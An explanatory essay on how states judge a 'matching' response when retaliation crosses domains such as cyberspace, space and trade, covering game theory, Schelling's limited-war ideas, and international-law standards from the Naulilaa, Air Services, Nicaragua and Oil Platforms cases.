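# Judging what counts as a matching response when retaliation crosses from one domain to another

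## What it means to match an attack, and why crossing domains makes it hard

A state that suffers an attack short of all-out war usually wants to answer it without making things much worse. Its leaders look for a response of about the same weight as the attack, so they have to decide what counts as a match. Strategists call the spheres in which states act against each other domains. American doctrine lists land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. Trade and finance work as domains too, since governments often answer military acts with sanctions.

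Retaliation in kind means answering an act with one that uses the same kind of weapon, hits the same kind of target or has the same kind of effect. Germany introduced poison gas in the First World War, and the Allies replied with gas. According to *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 RAND Corporation study of escalation, neither side saw the reply as much of a further step. A cross-domain response takes place in a different domain from the act that provoked it. Lindsay and Gartzke (2016), in *Cybersecurity and Cross-Domain Deterrence*, give the example of a state that threatens sanctions or a military strike in response to a cyber attack.

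The term "cross-domain" is ambiguous because an attack can cross domains by platform or by effect, as Manzo points out in *Deterrence and Escalation in Cross-domain Operations* (2011). A ground-launched missile that destroys a satellite crosses by platform. A hack of a military network stays within cyberspace by that test, but if the hackers' purpose is to keep aircraft on the ground, the effect falls in the air. Much of modern warfare routinely crosses domains by effect, and nobody finds that alarming in itself. The difficulty arises when a response is unlike the provocation and somebody has to judge whether the two match.

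Matching can also mean either equivalence or proportionality. Equivalence is equality on a stated measure, such as deaths, money lost or patrol boats sunk. Proportionality is looser, requiring only that a response not be excessive in relation to either the injury suffered or the aim pursued. A navy that loses one boat and sinks two has not responded equivalently, but it can still claim proportionality if sinking two was the least that would stop the attacks. A 2023 NDU Press article on cyberspace operations recommends a punishment slightly greater than the initial act, yet proportional to it. Two officials can therefore both ask for a "proportionate" response but have responses of different sizes in mind.

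### Why match at all

One motive for retaliation is a sense of balance, because one side has taken something and the other wants to get even. A second is deterrence. Biddle, in *Coercion Theory* (2020), explains deterrence by punishment as a threat of pain that can work only by influencing the adversary's decision. The adversary holds back because the punishment would be too painful. If an attack goes unanswered, the adversary may expect the next one to go unpunished too.

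Deterrence explains why a state hits back, but not why it would stop at parity, meaning a response equal in size to the provocation as the retaliating state measures it. A government that cared only about preventing a repeat might well hit ten times as hard. The prospect of a further reply holds it back, and a matched response, unlike a crushing one, shows where the state means to stop. Delmar recounts in *The Big Fist* that Thomas Schelling, the economist whose work runs through this whole subject, read the American raids after the 1964 Gulf of Tonkin incident as a message of this kind. The message can fail. Biddle notes that a coercing state may see the stakes as limited while its target does not, which is roughly what happened to the United States in Vietnam.

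Decision makers also face pressure from the public. In *Escalation Dynamics and Conflict Termination in Cyberspace* (2012), Lin describes intense pressure to "do something" right after a crisis begins. Jarno Limnéll found the same pressure, and mostly ad hoc policy responses, in INSS's *Proportional Response to Cyberattacks* (2017).

A response that serves one of these motives may not serve another. A covert hack might hurt the adversary badly but leave voters convinced that their government did nothing. A televised air strike on an empty runway satisfies voters but may not deter anyone.

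### From an eye for an eye to limited war

The oldest rule for matching is "an eye for an eye" in Exodus 21, known as the *lex talionis* or law of retaliation. *Lex Talionis in Exod 21:22-25* notes parallels in the Code of Hammurabi, the Babylonian law collection that contains the earliest known version of the principle. The rule was meant to limit what the injured party could take, though people now tend to quote it as a call for revenge. *An Eye for an Eye*, an essay on TheTorah.com, places it between annihilating the enemy and passively accepting aggression.

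Even this rule, with its like-for-like wording, ran into the matching problem. In a passage from the Talmud, a compilation of rabbinic debate, in the Posen Library's *Bavli Bava Kamma*, the rabbis argue over whether the offender should pay in money. One side asks what happens if one man's eye is big and the other's is little. The reply is that the law may be about eyesight, in which case the size of the eye is irrelevant. Otherwise, no court could execute a small man for killing a large one. That reply preserves literal equality by comparing the eye's function instead of the eye itself. But the Talmud's conclusion is that the offender pays in money, which requires setting a price for an eye.

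Tit-for-tat is the modern descendant of the *lex talionis*. The name comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose. Two players meet repeatedly, and each time they each choose to cooperate or defect. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. The rule became well known around 1980, when it won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments. Like the *lex talionis*, it limits retaliation to one defection for each defection, and it lets cooperation resume as soon as the other player cooperates. It copes badly with mistakes, since a player who misreads cooperation as defection will punish it. Matching is simple in this game because there are only two moves, and a player can always return the same one. A government choosing among air strikes, indictments, tariffs and malware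 can't always respond in kind, so it has to judge which response would be equivalent.

Schelling's account of limited war comes nearer to that situation. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980, first published in 1960) treats war between restrained enemies as tacit bargaining. Each side wants to win, but both want to avoid the worst, and they must settle on limits without being able to discuss them. To see whether people could do this, Schelling tried some puzzles on an informal sample of respondents. In one, two commanders with the same map each had to choose a line for their troops to occupy without communicating, and would clash if their lines overlapped or left a gap. Well over half of the players on each side drew their line along the river, while the 15 who avoided it drew 14 different lines.

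Schelling concluded that tacit limits have to differ in kind from the alternatives, because two sides have nothing to converge on when a limit is only a matter of degree. The armies of the Second World War refrained from using gas at all, which was a clear limit, whereas allowing some gas would have raised endless questions of how much, where and on whom. In Korea the line fell between atomic weapons and everything else for the same reason. An attack in a particular place with a particular weapon comes with ready-made limits, and a reply inside those limits is easy to read. A retaliator who picks another place and method makes it much harder for the other side to see what the new limits are, let alone respect them. Schelling compared the first such departure to "a kind of declaration of independence".

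### The three parts of the judgement

Suppose that hackers working for one state shut down another state's largest port for four days. What would match that?

The injured state first has to establish what was done, but Lin observes that the magnitude of a cyber attack may stay uncertain for a long time, and that leaders short of information may assume the worst. Intruders who only want to steal information use the same access paths and security flaws as those who want to break things, so the victim may struggle to tell spying from sabotage.

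The state then chooses a measure, the feature on which it compares the attack and the response. This could be days of closure, money lost, the fact that the target was civilian, or the principle that nobody attacks ports. The choice of measure can decide which response counts as a match. When Iran shot down an unmanned American drone in 2019, matching the number of aircraft lost would have meant a very different response from matching the number of deaths.

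The last part is the exchange rate, meaning how much harm in one domain a side treats as equal to one unit of harm in another. If *h* is the harm suffered, on whatever measure the state has picked, and *r* is the exchange rate, then a matching answer has size *r* × *h*. If the state replies in kind and closes the attacker's port for four days, both harms are measured in port-days, so *r* is 1 and nobody needs to think about it.

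Now suppose the injured state can't reach the attacker's port and is considering an air strike on radar stations. Say the closure cost $300 million and a radar station costs $50 million. Destroying six stations would match the closure in dollars, but that count leaves out the crews and the significance of bombing a country that has so far dropped no bombs. The injured state might decide that two stations are enough, while the attacker might think even one is too many. Port-days and radar stations aren't traded against each other, so neither state can cite a market exchange rate.

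A response in kind is appealing mostly because it avoids this third part, but it does so only if a unit is worth roughly the same to both sides. Manzo gives the case of a Chinese attack that destroys an American satellite. If satellites matter less to Chinese military operations than to American ones, destroying a Chinese satellite in return does China less harm than the original attack did the United States, and arguably falls short. Still, a state that answers satellite for satellite can at least point to the equal count, while a state that crosses domains has to supply an exchange rate between different kinds of harm, even if its leaders never state it.

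### Why states leave the original domain anyway

A state often can't reply in kind because it has nothing similar to hit. *Dangerous Thresholds* points out that a symmetrical response may be unavailable or irrelevant when the two sides' capabilities or vulnerabilities differ. The United States relies on satellites and computer networks more heavily than its potential adversaries do, so an adversary can do damage there that the United States cannot match by attacking the same kinds of targets.

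A like response can also be available but useless. Manzo considers a case in which an adversary disables American reconnaissance satellites. Shooting down the adversary's satellites would not give the United States its pictures back. Flying reconnaissance aircraft over the adversary's territory would, but the Air Force would first have to destroy air defences on the ground. This is proportionate as a way of restoring what the United States had lost, but it is also a bombing raid on or around another country's homeland, perhaps in answer to an attack that involved no explosion. Manzo worries that an adversary that did not know the American reasoning would find the threat illogical beforehand and the raid arbitrary afterwards.

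Legal and moral limits rule out other replies. A state that has given up chemical weapons cannot answer a chemical attack in kind, and *Dangerous Thresholds* describes the resulting dilemma, in which the state must either leave a painful attack unanswered or respond disproportionately and suffer the consequences.

Secrecy is the reason most particular to cyberspace. Offensive cyber operations rely on flaws in the target's systems, and Lin notes that a flaw stays useful only until somebody fixes it. A state that hacks back may use up a tool it spent years preparing, and it can't reveal the tool beforehand as a threat. Lindsay and Gartzke ask what counts as a credible signal if the means of punishment must stay secret. Sanctions and missiles don't have this problem because everyone already knows about them.

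States cross domains either because they must or because they are stronger in another domain, and they did so long before computers. Lindsay and Gartzke give the example of Sparta, which tried to deter Athens with its army while Athens tried to deter Sparta with its navy. Yet having every option does not make the choice easier. Fletcher Forum's *Unclear Thresholds for Escalatory Dynamics in Cyberspace Undermine Deterrence* recounts White House discussions about Russian cyber activity in which the United States had the full range of responses available, had no clear idea which would count as appropriate, and did nothing.

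### Escalation and thresholds

A bad match risks escalation, which here means, following *Dangerous Thresholds*, a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. Because only one side has to see it that way, a government can escalate while sincerely believing it has not. Lin and the RAND study both call this inadvertent escalation.

A threshold is a line between kinds of action that one or both sides regard as significant, so that crossing it matters more than the added harm alone would suggest. The war against Japan shows that an attack's significance can differ greatly from the harm it does. According to the RAND study, the firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 caused more death and damage than any later air attack, including Hiroshima, though the ranking depends on which estimates one accepts. American and Japanese leaders nevertheless saw Hiroshima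 as the start of a new phase. American submarines crippled the Japanese economy over several years, but no single sinking marked such a change.

Thresholds exist in people's minds, and people may disagree about where a threshold is. During NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia, alliance planners used Tomahawk cruise missiles against an air-defence target because the missiles suited the job. Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw their first use as a major escalation.

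That misreading involved a familiar kind of weapon in an air war already under way. For space and cyberspace, Manzo argues, countries lack even the rough shared ranking they once had for weapons, from conventional through chemical and biological to nuclear. Manzo imagines China dazzling American satellites with lasers during a crisis, and the United States replying with a cyber attack that scrambles China's space-tracking data. An American official could call the reply proportionate, since it does no physical damage and affects only systems that China is already using against the United States. A Chinese official could object that the Americans had extended the conflict into a new domain. And if that official could not tell whether the attack was aimed at military networks or at those that support domestic security, the reply might look like an attempt to bring down the regime.

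## Which legal standard the response has to meet

An American official who calls the scrambling of China's tracking data proportionate is making a legal claim as well as a strategic one. International law has no single test of proportionality, because the term means different things for an embargo, a suspended treaty and an air strike. A government's lawyers therefore have to classify the response before they can judge its size, and the classification often decides whether the response is lawful. In three well-known cases, from 1928, 1986 and 2003, the state that retaliated had lost before the judges considered the size of its response.

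### Unfriendly but lawful acts

Retorsion is an unfriendly act that breaks no legal obligation. *Countermeasures*, part of the UN International Law Commission's commentary on the 2001 Articles on State Responsibility, gives the examples of cutting back diplomatic contacts, imposing an embargo and withdrawing voluntary aid. A state is free to do these things anyway, so it does not need to justify them, and no proportionality test applies. A government could therefore respond to the hacking of one email server by cancelling a billion dollars of voluntary aid.

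An act that breaches no obligation is retorsion, however harsh it is. The same embargo may be retorsion against one country and breach a trade treaty with another, in which case the state needs a legal excuse for it. Much of the work of classifying a sanction is checking which treaties the two states have signed.

### Countermeasures

The law of countermeasures allows a state to respond to another state's breach of its obligations with a non-forcible act that would otherwise be unlawful, such as freezing government assets that a treaty protects. The rules grew out of cases on reprisals, an older term that also covered armed action.

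One of the oldest relevant cases is the Naulilaa arbitration of 1928, printed in *Arbitrage entre le Portugal et l'Allemagne* (1929). In October 1914, while Portugal was still neutral, a German official named Schultze-Jena crossed into Portuguese Angola to arrange supplies and mail for German South-West Africa. He brought an armed party and an interpreter who spoke poor Portuguese. At the fort of Naulilaa, a Portuguese lieutenant seized the bridle of Schultze-Jena's horse, Schultze-Jena aimed a carbine, and the lieutenant ordered his men to fire. Schultze-Jena and two officers died. In response, German troops destroyed several Portuguese posts along the border, and in December an expedition took Naulilaa.

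The arbitrators rejected Germany's defence on three grounds. First, the deaths came from a chain of misunderstandings, not a Portuguese breach of international law, so Germany had nothing to retaliate for. Second, Germany had made no demand before attacking. It pointed to radio messages about the killings, but German posts had sent these to each other to pass on the news. Third, six acts of reprisal for one incident were plainly out of proportion. Germany also cited the expulsion of a vice-consul, but the arbitrators treated this as at most an unfriendly act, which justified a diplomatic protest, not an armed attack.

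Scholars of the time disagreed about whether a reprisal had to match the offence even roughly. The arbitrators left that open and held only that a reprisal out of all proportion was unlawful, which is a very loose limit. They also recorded that the Portuguese commander badly misjudged the strength and intentions of the German expedition in December, which aimed only to destroy the fort where the three Germans had died and then went home. He retreated much further than planned, and a revolt spread through the territory he had left.

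Fifty years later, a dispute with lower stakes was judged by a stricter standard. Pan Am wanted to fly from the American west coast to Paris, with a change to a smaller plane in London. France said its air agreement with the United States forbade the change, and in May 1978 it refused to let the passengers off in Paris. The United States responded with an order barring French airlines from flying to the west coast via Montreal. The order never took effect because the two governments agreed to arbitrate, but they still asked the tribunal whether the American action had been lawful.

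In the *Air Services Agreement Case* (1978), the tribunal applied the rule that a countermeasure must have "some degree of equivalence" with the breach. It considered the principle at stake as well as Pan Am's losses and the losses that the French airlines would have suffered. Given that American air policy as a whole rested on agreements with many other countries, the American order did not look "clearly disproportionate" to the tribunal. Neither government had supplied evidence that could settle the point, and the tribunal said that judging proportionality is not easy and can at best be done by approximation.

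The American order concerned the same routes as the French action, but its economic effect was rather more severe, according to the United Nations' *Article 51. Proportionality*. One arbitrator, Reuter, accepted the legal reasoning but had serious doubts that the order was proportionate. His doubts are understandable because a principle's importance can't be measured in money and the injured state judges that importance for itself, so taking principles into account will usually allow a larger response.

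Weighing rights as well as losses can also narrow the range of lawful responses, as the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros case showed. Hungary had refused to finish a system of dams on the Danube that it had agreed in 1977 to build with Czechoslovakia, and Czechoslovakia then diverted the river on its own. In 1997 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, agreed that Hungary had broken the treaty without justification, but held that the diversion was disproportionate. Czechoslovakia had taken control of a shared river and deprived Hungary of its right to a fair share of it, with continuing damage to the ecology of the river's banks. The judges based their decision on the kind of right the diversion overrode, and did not compare the value of the water with that of the unfinished dams.

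The Commission drew on both cases for Article 51 of its 2001 Articles (unrelated to Article 51 of the UN Charter). Countermeasures must be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account the gravity of the wrongful act and the rights in question. An earlier draft had only forbidden disproportionate countermeasures, but the Commission preferred the positive wording because it feared that a negative one would leave too much latitude to states inclined to abuse it. World Trade Organization arbitrators put figures on the injury, and the European Union's Anti-Coercion Instrument adopts the word "commensurate" for economic pressure, but Article 51 itself gives no formula for comparing harm in one domain with a response in another. Under Article 51, a state starts from the harm it suffered, then adjusts the permitted response up or down for the gravity of the act and the rights in question,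 neither of which can be quantified.

A state may respond outside the domain of the original wrong. The Commission considered but rejected limiting countermeasures to the obligation that the wrongdoer had broken or a closely related one. Such a limit could leave an injured state with no lawful countermeasure, since no state may answer torture with torture, and the injured state may owe the wrongdoer no corresponding duty that it could suspend. But the Commission said in *Countermeasures* that a response on the same or a related obligation is more likely to be judged proportionate, and cited the air services dispute as an example.

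Countermeasures must also aim to make the wrongdoer stop and make amends, not to punish it. The injured state must first demand compliance and offer to negotiate, must target only the responsible state, and should choose reversible steps where it can. The size limit is partly separate from these requirements. If nothing less than three times the injury would make the offender stop, a response of that size would be necessary but would probably still fail Article 51. The limit guards against the danger the air services tribunal saw in any countermeasure, that of provoking another. The tribunal wanted countermeasures to be "a wager on the wisdom, not on the weakness of the other Party".

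### Self-defence, measured two ways

A countermeasure may not involve force, however closely it matches the injury. A state that wants to reply with an air strike must justify it as self-defence, a right the UN Charter preserves for states that have suffered an armed attack. Under customary law, the response must also be necessary and proportionate, though lawyers disagree about what it must be proportionate to.

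One view is that the response should be measured against the attack. In the Nicaragua case of 1986, the United States had mined Nicaraguan waters and attacked ports and oil installations. It claimed to be defending El Salvador, whose rebels had received weapons from Nicaragua. The International Court of Justice held that supplying weapons to rebels was not an armed attack, so the claim failed on that ground alone. It added that the American operations could not have been proportionate to the aid anyway. The court's general rule was that self-defence covers only measures "proportional to the armed attack and necessary to respond to it".

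The International Court of Justice (2003) made a similar comparison in the Oil Platforms case, which arose from the war between Iran and Iraq. On 16 October 1987 a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker under the American flag, and injured six of the crew. Three days later American forces attacked Iranian oil platforms. On 14 April 1988 the American warship *Samuel B. Roberts* struck a mine, which injured ten sailors. Four days later the United States attacked two more platform complexes as part of Operation Praying Mantis, which also destroyed two Iranian frigates and other vessels and aircraft.

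The judges found that the United States had not proved that Iran fired the missile or laid the mine. Other mines nearby carried serial numbers matching Iranian ones, which the judges called "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". They were also not satisfied that attacking the platforms was necessary. Washington had complained to Tehran repeatedly about minelaying and attacks on shipping, but there was no evidence that it had ever complained about military activity on the platforms. The first attack might have been proportionate if the other conditions had been met. The judges found the second disproportionate because they weighed the whole of Praying Mantis against one warship that was damaged but not sunk, with no deaths.

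Much depended on which events counted as part of each side's act. The United States presented the mine as the latest in a series of Iranian attacks. The judges found too little in that series that was proven or aimed at the United States, so they compared a large naval operation with a single mine. A government that responds to one incident as part of a larger operation should expect a court to judge the whole operation.

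The other view judges a response by what it needs to achieve. O'Meara (2025), in *Exploring the Necessity and Proportionality of Self-Defense in the Cyber Context*, argues that a state may use whatever force it needs to halt or repel an armed attack, and perhaps to prevent an imminent one, but no more. The force must also not cause excessive overall harm to civilians or other states. On this view, the size of the original attack matters mainly as evidence of how much force will stop it.

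The two readings can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a rocket crew in a fortified position has killed one soldier and is about to fire again, and the only way to stop it will kill twenty people. Under the first reading, which compares the response with the attack, twenty deaths for one looks excessive. Under the second, which compares it with the purpose of stopping the attack, the response is lawful if nothing less would work. Now suppose a raid has killed two hundred people and the attacker has clearly finished. The first reading would allow a heavy response, though the separate requirement of necessity ought to rule it out. The second does not allow one, because the attack is already over.

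On the second reading, parity has no legal weight, so a minister who announces that the country has hit back exactly as hard as it was hit is applying the wrong test.

The cases don't clearly favour either standard. The Nicaragua formula mentions both the attack and what is needed to answer it, and in Oil Platforms the United States failed on both counts. The standards also overlap in practice, since a response many times larger than the attack starts to look like punishment. In *Separate Opinion of Judge Simma*, Simma (2003) suspected that the United States had used the two incidents to "teach Iran a broader lesson". Simma found reasons in the American documents for choosing the platforms as targets, but none of the reasoning that self-defence requires.

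On either reading, the responding state makes the first assessment, but that assessment is not final. The International Court of Justice held that necessity is an objective test that leaves no "measure of discretion" to the state claiming self-defence.

### Belligerent reprisals

Once two states are at war, their attacks mostly don't have to match each other, since each may attack the other's forces within the laws of war. Matching matters again when one side breaks those laws and the other responds with a belligerent reprisal, an act that would otherwise break the laws of war, carried out to make the enemy stop breaking them. One example is the Allies' use of gas in the First World War after Germany had used it.

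Customary law allows a reprisal only in response to a serious violation by the enemy, and only as a last resort after a warning. The highest level of government must make the decision. The reprisal must be proportionate to the violation, and it must end when the enemy complies.

Treaties forbid reprisals against most of the possible targets. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 protect the wounded, medical personnel, prisoners of war and civilians in enemy hands. Additional Protocol I of 1977 extends the ban to the civilian population in general, civilian property, cultural sites, food and water supplies, the natural environment, and dams and nuclear power stations. But the United States never ratified the Protocol, and Britain reserved the right, after a formal warning, to respond to serious and deliberate attacks on its civilians with measures the Protocol would otherwise prohibit. The Chemical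 Weapons Convention forbids replying with gas under any circumstances.

For most states, then, the most literal matching response is illegal. A government whose city has been bombed may not bomb a city in return. It may strike the enemy's army, but it was already allowed to do that.

### Answering a cyber operation

Governments widely accept that existing law applies to cyber operations, and in 2024 the African Union and the European Union both adopted common positions that recognise a right of self-defence in cyberspace. Few rules are specific to cyberspace, so lawyers mostly work by analogy. In the influential but non-binding *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a group of international experts restated the law as a set of rules.

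There is little dispute that a response may cross domains. Jeremy Wright, then Britain's attorney general, said in 2018 that a countermeasure need not be symmetrical and that Britain could answer a cyber intrusion by other means. Germany took the same position in 2021. Wright also said that a state need not always give notice before responding to a covert intrusion, which is hard to reconcile with the Commission's requirement of a prior demand. For self-defence, O'Meara likewise finds no requirement that the means match, so a state may answer a cyber operation with conventional force if the operation was an armed attack.

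The example of the port that hackers closed for four days shows why that condition matters. If the intruders had only copied files, they might have broken no international law, and the victim could respond only with retorsion. If they breached an obligation without using force, the victim could take countermeasures, perhaps by freezing assets or suspending its duties under a treaty, but it could not bomb even one radar station. The victim could consider a strike only if closing the port amounted to an armed attack, and the targets would then have to be military ones connected with that attack. Air-defence radars have no connection with hacking a port, so destroying enough of them to match the loss in dollars is probably unlawful in all three cases.

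States decide whether a cyber operation amounts to an armed attack by looking at its scale and effects, a test that still has no clear threshold. The Commission warns that a state takes countermeasures at its own risk and may itself become the wrongdoer if it is mistaken about who did what. O'Meara notes that attackers can make an operation appear to come from another country, and that private groups carry out many operations. A few governments and scholars, along with most of the Tallinn experts, think a victim state may use force against such a group on the territory of a state that is unwilling or unable to stop it. France has rejected this for cyber operations.

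Even in self-defence, answering a cyberattack with another cyberattack can be riskier than responding with conventional force. Military networks often share cables, satellites and routers with civilian ones, and some malware copies itself from machine to machine. O'Meara argues that a state that cannot foresee how far its malware will spread may be unable to satisfy proportionality, in which case it cannot lawfully use that malware. The likely effects of a conventional strike on a known building may be easier to estimate, though it can also go wrong. O'Meara advises defenders to limit their first response until they know the full extent of the threat.

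### Force that falls short of an armed attack

The UN Charter forbids the "use of force" but permits self-defence only against an "armed attack". In the Nicaragua case the judges treated only the gravest uses of force as armed attacks. A state can therefore suffer unlawful force and have no right to reply with force.

If another navy deliberately rams and dents a state's patrol boat, and this counts as force but not an armed attack, the state may not ram a boat in return, even though that would be the obvious match. It has to freeze a bank account or suspend a treaty instead, and then explain why the sum frozen is commensurate with a dented hull. Elsewhere the law makes a like-for-like response easier to defend, but in this gap it pushes the victim into another domain, where the victim has to work out how to compare the two harms.

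The Commission accepted this result when it excluded force from countermeasures, and O'Meara agrees that states may take only non-forcible measures in response to anything less than an armed attack. The rule is attractive because it stops a minor clash between two boats from giving either country a legal case for war. But it also gives an aggressor an incentive to keep each blow just below the level of an armed attack.

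Simma thought the rule too strict. In 1986 the judges had said that lesser uses of force could justify "proportionate counter-measures" by the victim, and Simma argued that in context they must have meant military ones. Simma would allow the victim to use only limited force, immediately, against the specific source of the harm, while the incident is going on. That would presumably let a warship fire on a boat that was laying mines in its path. It would not permit an attack on oil platforms four days later, which Simma considered too remote from the incidents in every sense. The majority in 2003 did not take up the argument. The Tallinn experts also disagreed about whether countermeasures could involve force, and most thought they could not.

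The United States does not distinguish between an illegal use of force and an armed attack when deciding whether a state may defend itself. Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, said in 2012 that the right of self-defence potentially applies to any illegal use of force. This position removes the incentive to stay just below the threshold for an armed attack, but it leaves only necessity and proportionality to limit the response.

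Another proposal is to assess small attacks together, so that a series of them can amount to an armed attack. This would suit cyberspace, where most operations are too minor to count as force on their own. O'Meara finds growing support for the idea, including in the European Union's 2024 declaration, but does not regard it as settled law. Simma rejected it, seeing no "qualitative jump" from repeated minor acts to an armed attack. If the idea is accepted, the victim will have to decide how many past incidents its response covers, and the attacker is unlikely to agree on the number.

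| Type of response | What lawyers compare | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Unfriendly but lawful act | Nothing | None, provided the act breaks no obligation |
| Countermeasure | Effects of the response with the injury suffered, adjusted for the gravity of the wrong and the rights in question | Commensurate with the injury, even if only a larger response would work; no force |
| Self-defence, compared with the attack | The whole operation with the armed attack | Broadly the scale of the attack, and only what is necessary |
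| Self-defence, compared with its purpose | The force used with the force needed to halt or repel the attack | The least force that will do so, without excessive harm to civilians or other states |
| Defensive force below an armed attack (disputed) | The force used with the particular incident | For Simma, immediate force against the source of the harm; for O'Meara, no force |
| Belligerent reprisal | The reprisal with the enemy's violation of the laws of war | Proportionate to the violation, never against prohibited targets, and over once the enemy complies |

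## Choosing what to compare: weapon, target, effect or principle

A government legally advised to weigh its response against the injury still has to decide which feature of the injury to weigh. Sometimes the choice makes no difference. In the summer of 2019, Iran seized a British tanker in retaliation for the detention of an Iranian ship, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that August. Each side had taken a ship by much the same method, in a dispute over the right to do so, and nobody needed to say which of these similarities mattered. When a response crosses domains, it may resemble the injury in some ways but not others, so a response that matches on one measure can be far too large on another.

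### Four measures

The simplest comparison is by weapon. A government can count weapons, as Iran did in 2025 when it said it had fired as many missiles at an American base as the United States had dropped bombs on its nuclear sites. Observers can often identify a weapon well before they know how much damage it did. Some of the best-known thresholds also depend on the type of weapon. *Thresholds in Cyberspace* (Schneider, 2020) lists the use of nuclear weapons, the taboo on chemical and biological ones, and the line between unmanned and manned systems.

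The type of weapon is a poor guide to the harm it does. Farrell and Glaser (2017) point out in *The Role of Effects, Saliencies and Norms in U.S. Cyberwar Doctrine* that the United States can build nuclear weapons less destructive than its largest conventional explosives. The harm from malware varies even more, since one program may deface a website while another may flood a valley.

A state can instead match the target and use whatever weapon suits it. If hackers have wrecked its oil refineries, it bombs refineries in the attacker's country. Farrell and Glaser suggest this for a government that wants to show it intends comparable damage and no more. The link between the two acts is easy to see, but the law will often forbid such retaliation when the first target was civilian. The two sides may also value the same type of target very differently, as with the satellites in Manzo's example.

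Comparing effects means judging an attack by its results, such as deaths, physical damage, money lost or military capability lost, regardless of the method used. This is the most flexible approach because every attack has effects, whatever its domain. However, how severe an attack seems can depend on which effect is measured, since a blackout may cost a great deal of money and kill nobody.

The last possibility is to compare the principles at stake, as the air services tribunal did in 1978. Suppose a coastguard seizes a fishing boat in disputed waters. The boat is worth little, but its government may fear that doing nothing would concede the waters. It could send more boats, with an escort, to fish in the same place, which would reassert its claim with little harm to anyone. But, as in the air services case, nobody can say how much a principle is worth, and the opponent may well think a different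 one is at stake.

### The case for comparing effects

In 2011, American officials argued for comparing effects. That May, the White House published a cyberspace strategy in which it promised to respond to hostile acts in cyberspace as it would to any other threat to the country. The Wall Street Journal soon reported that the Pentagon was considering whether a cyberattack could count as a use of force if it caused the death, damage or serious disruption that a conventional attack would cause. One military official told the newspaper that if somebody shut down the American power grid, the United States might put a missile down one of the attacker's smokestacks.

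The Defense Department gave Congress a more careful version in November. It said the United States would interpret hostile acts in cyberspace by their purpose, effects and context, and was prepared to respond militarily in cyberspace or other domains, according to Manzo's *When Would Cyber War Lead to Real War?* General Martin Dempsey, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later said it was wrong to assume that a destructive cyberattack would necessarily bring a cyber response.

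Manzo had made the argument at length in December 2011. The United States does not regard an air attack on a ship as inherently more or less serious than a naval attack on the same ship. It tries to deter both and chooses its response according to the damage and its own objectives. Manzo saw no reason to treat space and cyberspace differently. Attacks there range from "a tap on the shoulder to a fist in the face", so knowing only that a state has extended a conflict into one of these domains is little help in judging how far it has escalated.

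Manzo counts an attack's effects in other domains as well as in the one attacked. Suppose a hack does trivial damage to computers but leaves American forces less able to stop conventional missiles when war seems imminent. Manzo thinks the response should aim to protect those forces, whether by a cyberattack, an attack on the enemy's sensors or a strike on its missile forces.

The effects of an attack are harder to measure than they first appear, because its importance depends on its timing and on what it enables the attacker to do next. Manzo notes that once a conventional war has started, both sides may expect attacks on military satellites. The same attacks during a crisis could start a war, because each side fears that the other will blind it first.

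Farrell and Glaser reach a similar position from deterrence theory. A state whose valley floods suffers the same loss whether the attacker bombed the dam or hacked its controls. If states care mainly about the size of their losses, a threat deters them when the threatened loss is large and credible enough, and the means matter little. Consistent with this, the United States relied partly on tactical nuclear weapons during the Cold War to deter a conventional Soviet invasion. It has also kept open the option of a nuclear response to a biological attack, partly because it has no biological weapons.

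Farrell and Glaser conclude that a conventional strike will often be a better response to a cyberattack than another cyberattack. It is easier to threaten openly, and its effects are easier to predict. The Stuxnet malware damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, but it also infected many unrelated computers in Iran and elsewhere, though it did not physically damage them.

It is hard to match an attack with a weapon whose damage is unpredictable. In the case of the port that hackers closed for four days at a cost of $300 million, suppose a conventional strike would do between $250 million and $350 million of damage, while a retaliatory hack has an even chance of doing nothing or doing $600 million. Both average $300 million, but only the strike would reliably come close to that figure, because the hack would always do $300 million too much or too little.

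Farrell and Glaser allow that unpredictability sometimes helps. A state that launches an attack it cannot fully control shows that it is willing to run risks, which may win it concessions in a limited war. But such a state is trying to frighten its opponent and has largely given up on a matching response.

### Schmitt's criteria

Adding up harm alone does not distinguish economic pressure from force. Tariffs can ruin an industry and a border skirmish may kill one soldier, yet governments treat only the skirmish as force. Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, addressed this problem in a 1999 article on computer network attacks.

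Schmitt argued that what states really care about is consequences, and that the law looks at the instrument because it is a convenient shorthand for them. Armed force usually does physical harm, quickly and directly, whereas economic and political pressure usually does not. Hacking breaks the shorthand because the same instrument can do either. So Schmitt listed the features that distinguish the consequences of armed force, and proposed asking how far a given cyber operation shares them:

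- severity: how much injury or physical destruction the operation causes
- immediacy: how soon the harm appears
- directness: how few steps separate the act from the harm
- invasiveness: how far the act intrudes into the target state
- measurability: how easily anyone can identify and quantify the harm
- presumptive legitimacy: whether acts of this type are generally lawful, as propaganda and much economic pressure are

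Schmitt later directed the project that produced the *Tallinn Manual*. Its experts kept most of this list and added the operation's military character and the degree of state involvement. They treated severity as the most important factor and described the list as a guide to how states are likely to judge an operation, rather than a legal test.

The port shows how the criteria work. The closure was immediate, easy to measure in days, and resulted from an intrusion into another country's control systems. It was also fairly direct, although much of the $300 million loss would have passed through shippers and factories further along. The case for calling it force is weak on severity, since nobody was hurt and nothing broke. If an embargo instead cost the same port $300 million over a year, the loss would build up slowly, through the decisions of many traders and without any intrusion. The embargo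 would also presumably be lawful unless a treaty forbade it. The hack therefore looks much more like force than the embargo does, even though the losses are equal.

Schmitt did not weight the criteria, so two competent lawyers could still disagree about the port. The criteria are also meant for deciding whether an operation crosses the legal threshold for force, not how large the response should be.

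### When equal effects do not seem equal

Farrell and Glaser supply the best counterexample to their own starting point. In their example, a cyberattack stops trading on the New York Stock Exchange for several weeks and seriously damages the American economy. The United States responds by bombing the business district of the attacker's capital, destroying property worth exactly what the cyberattack cost without killing or wounding anyone. The response matches the attack in total cost, but Farrell and Glaser think other countries would still see it as a substantial escalation, and they are probably right.

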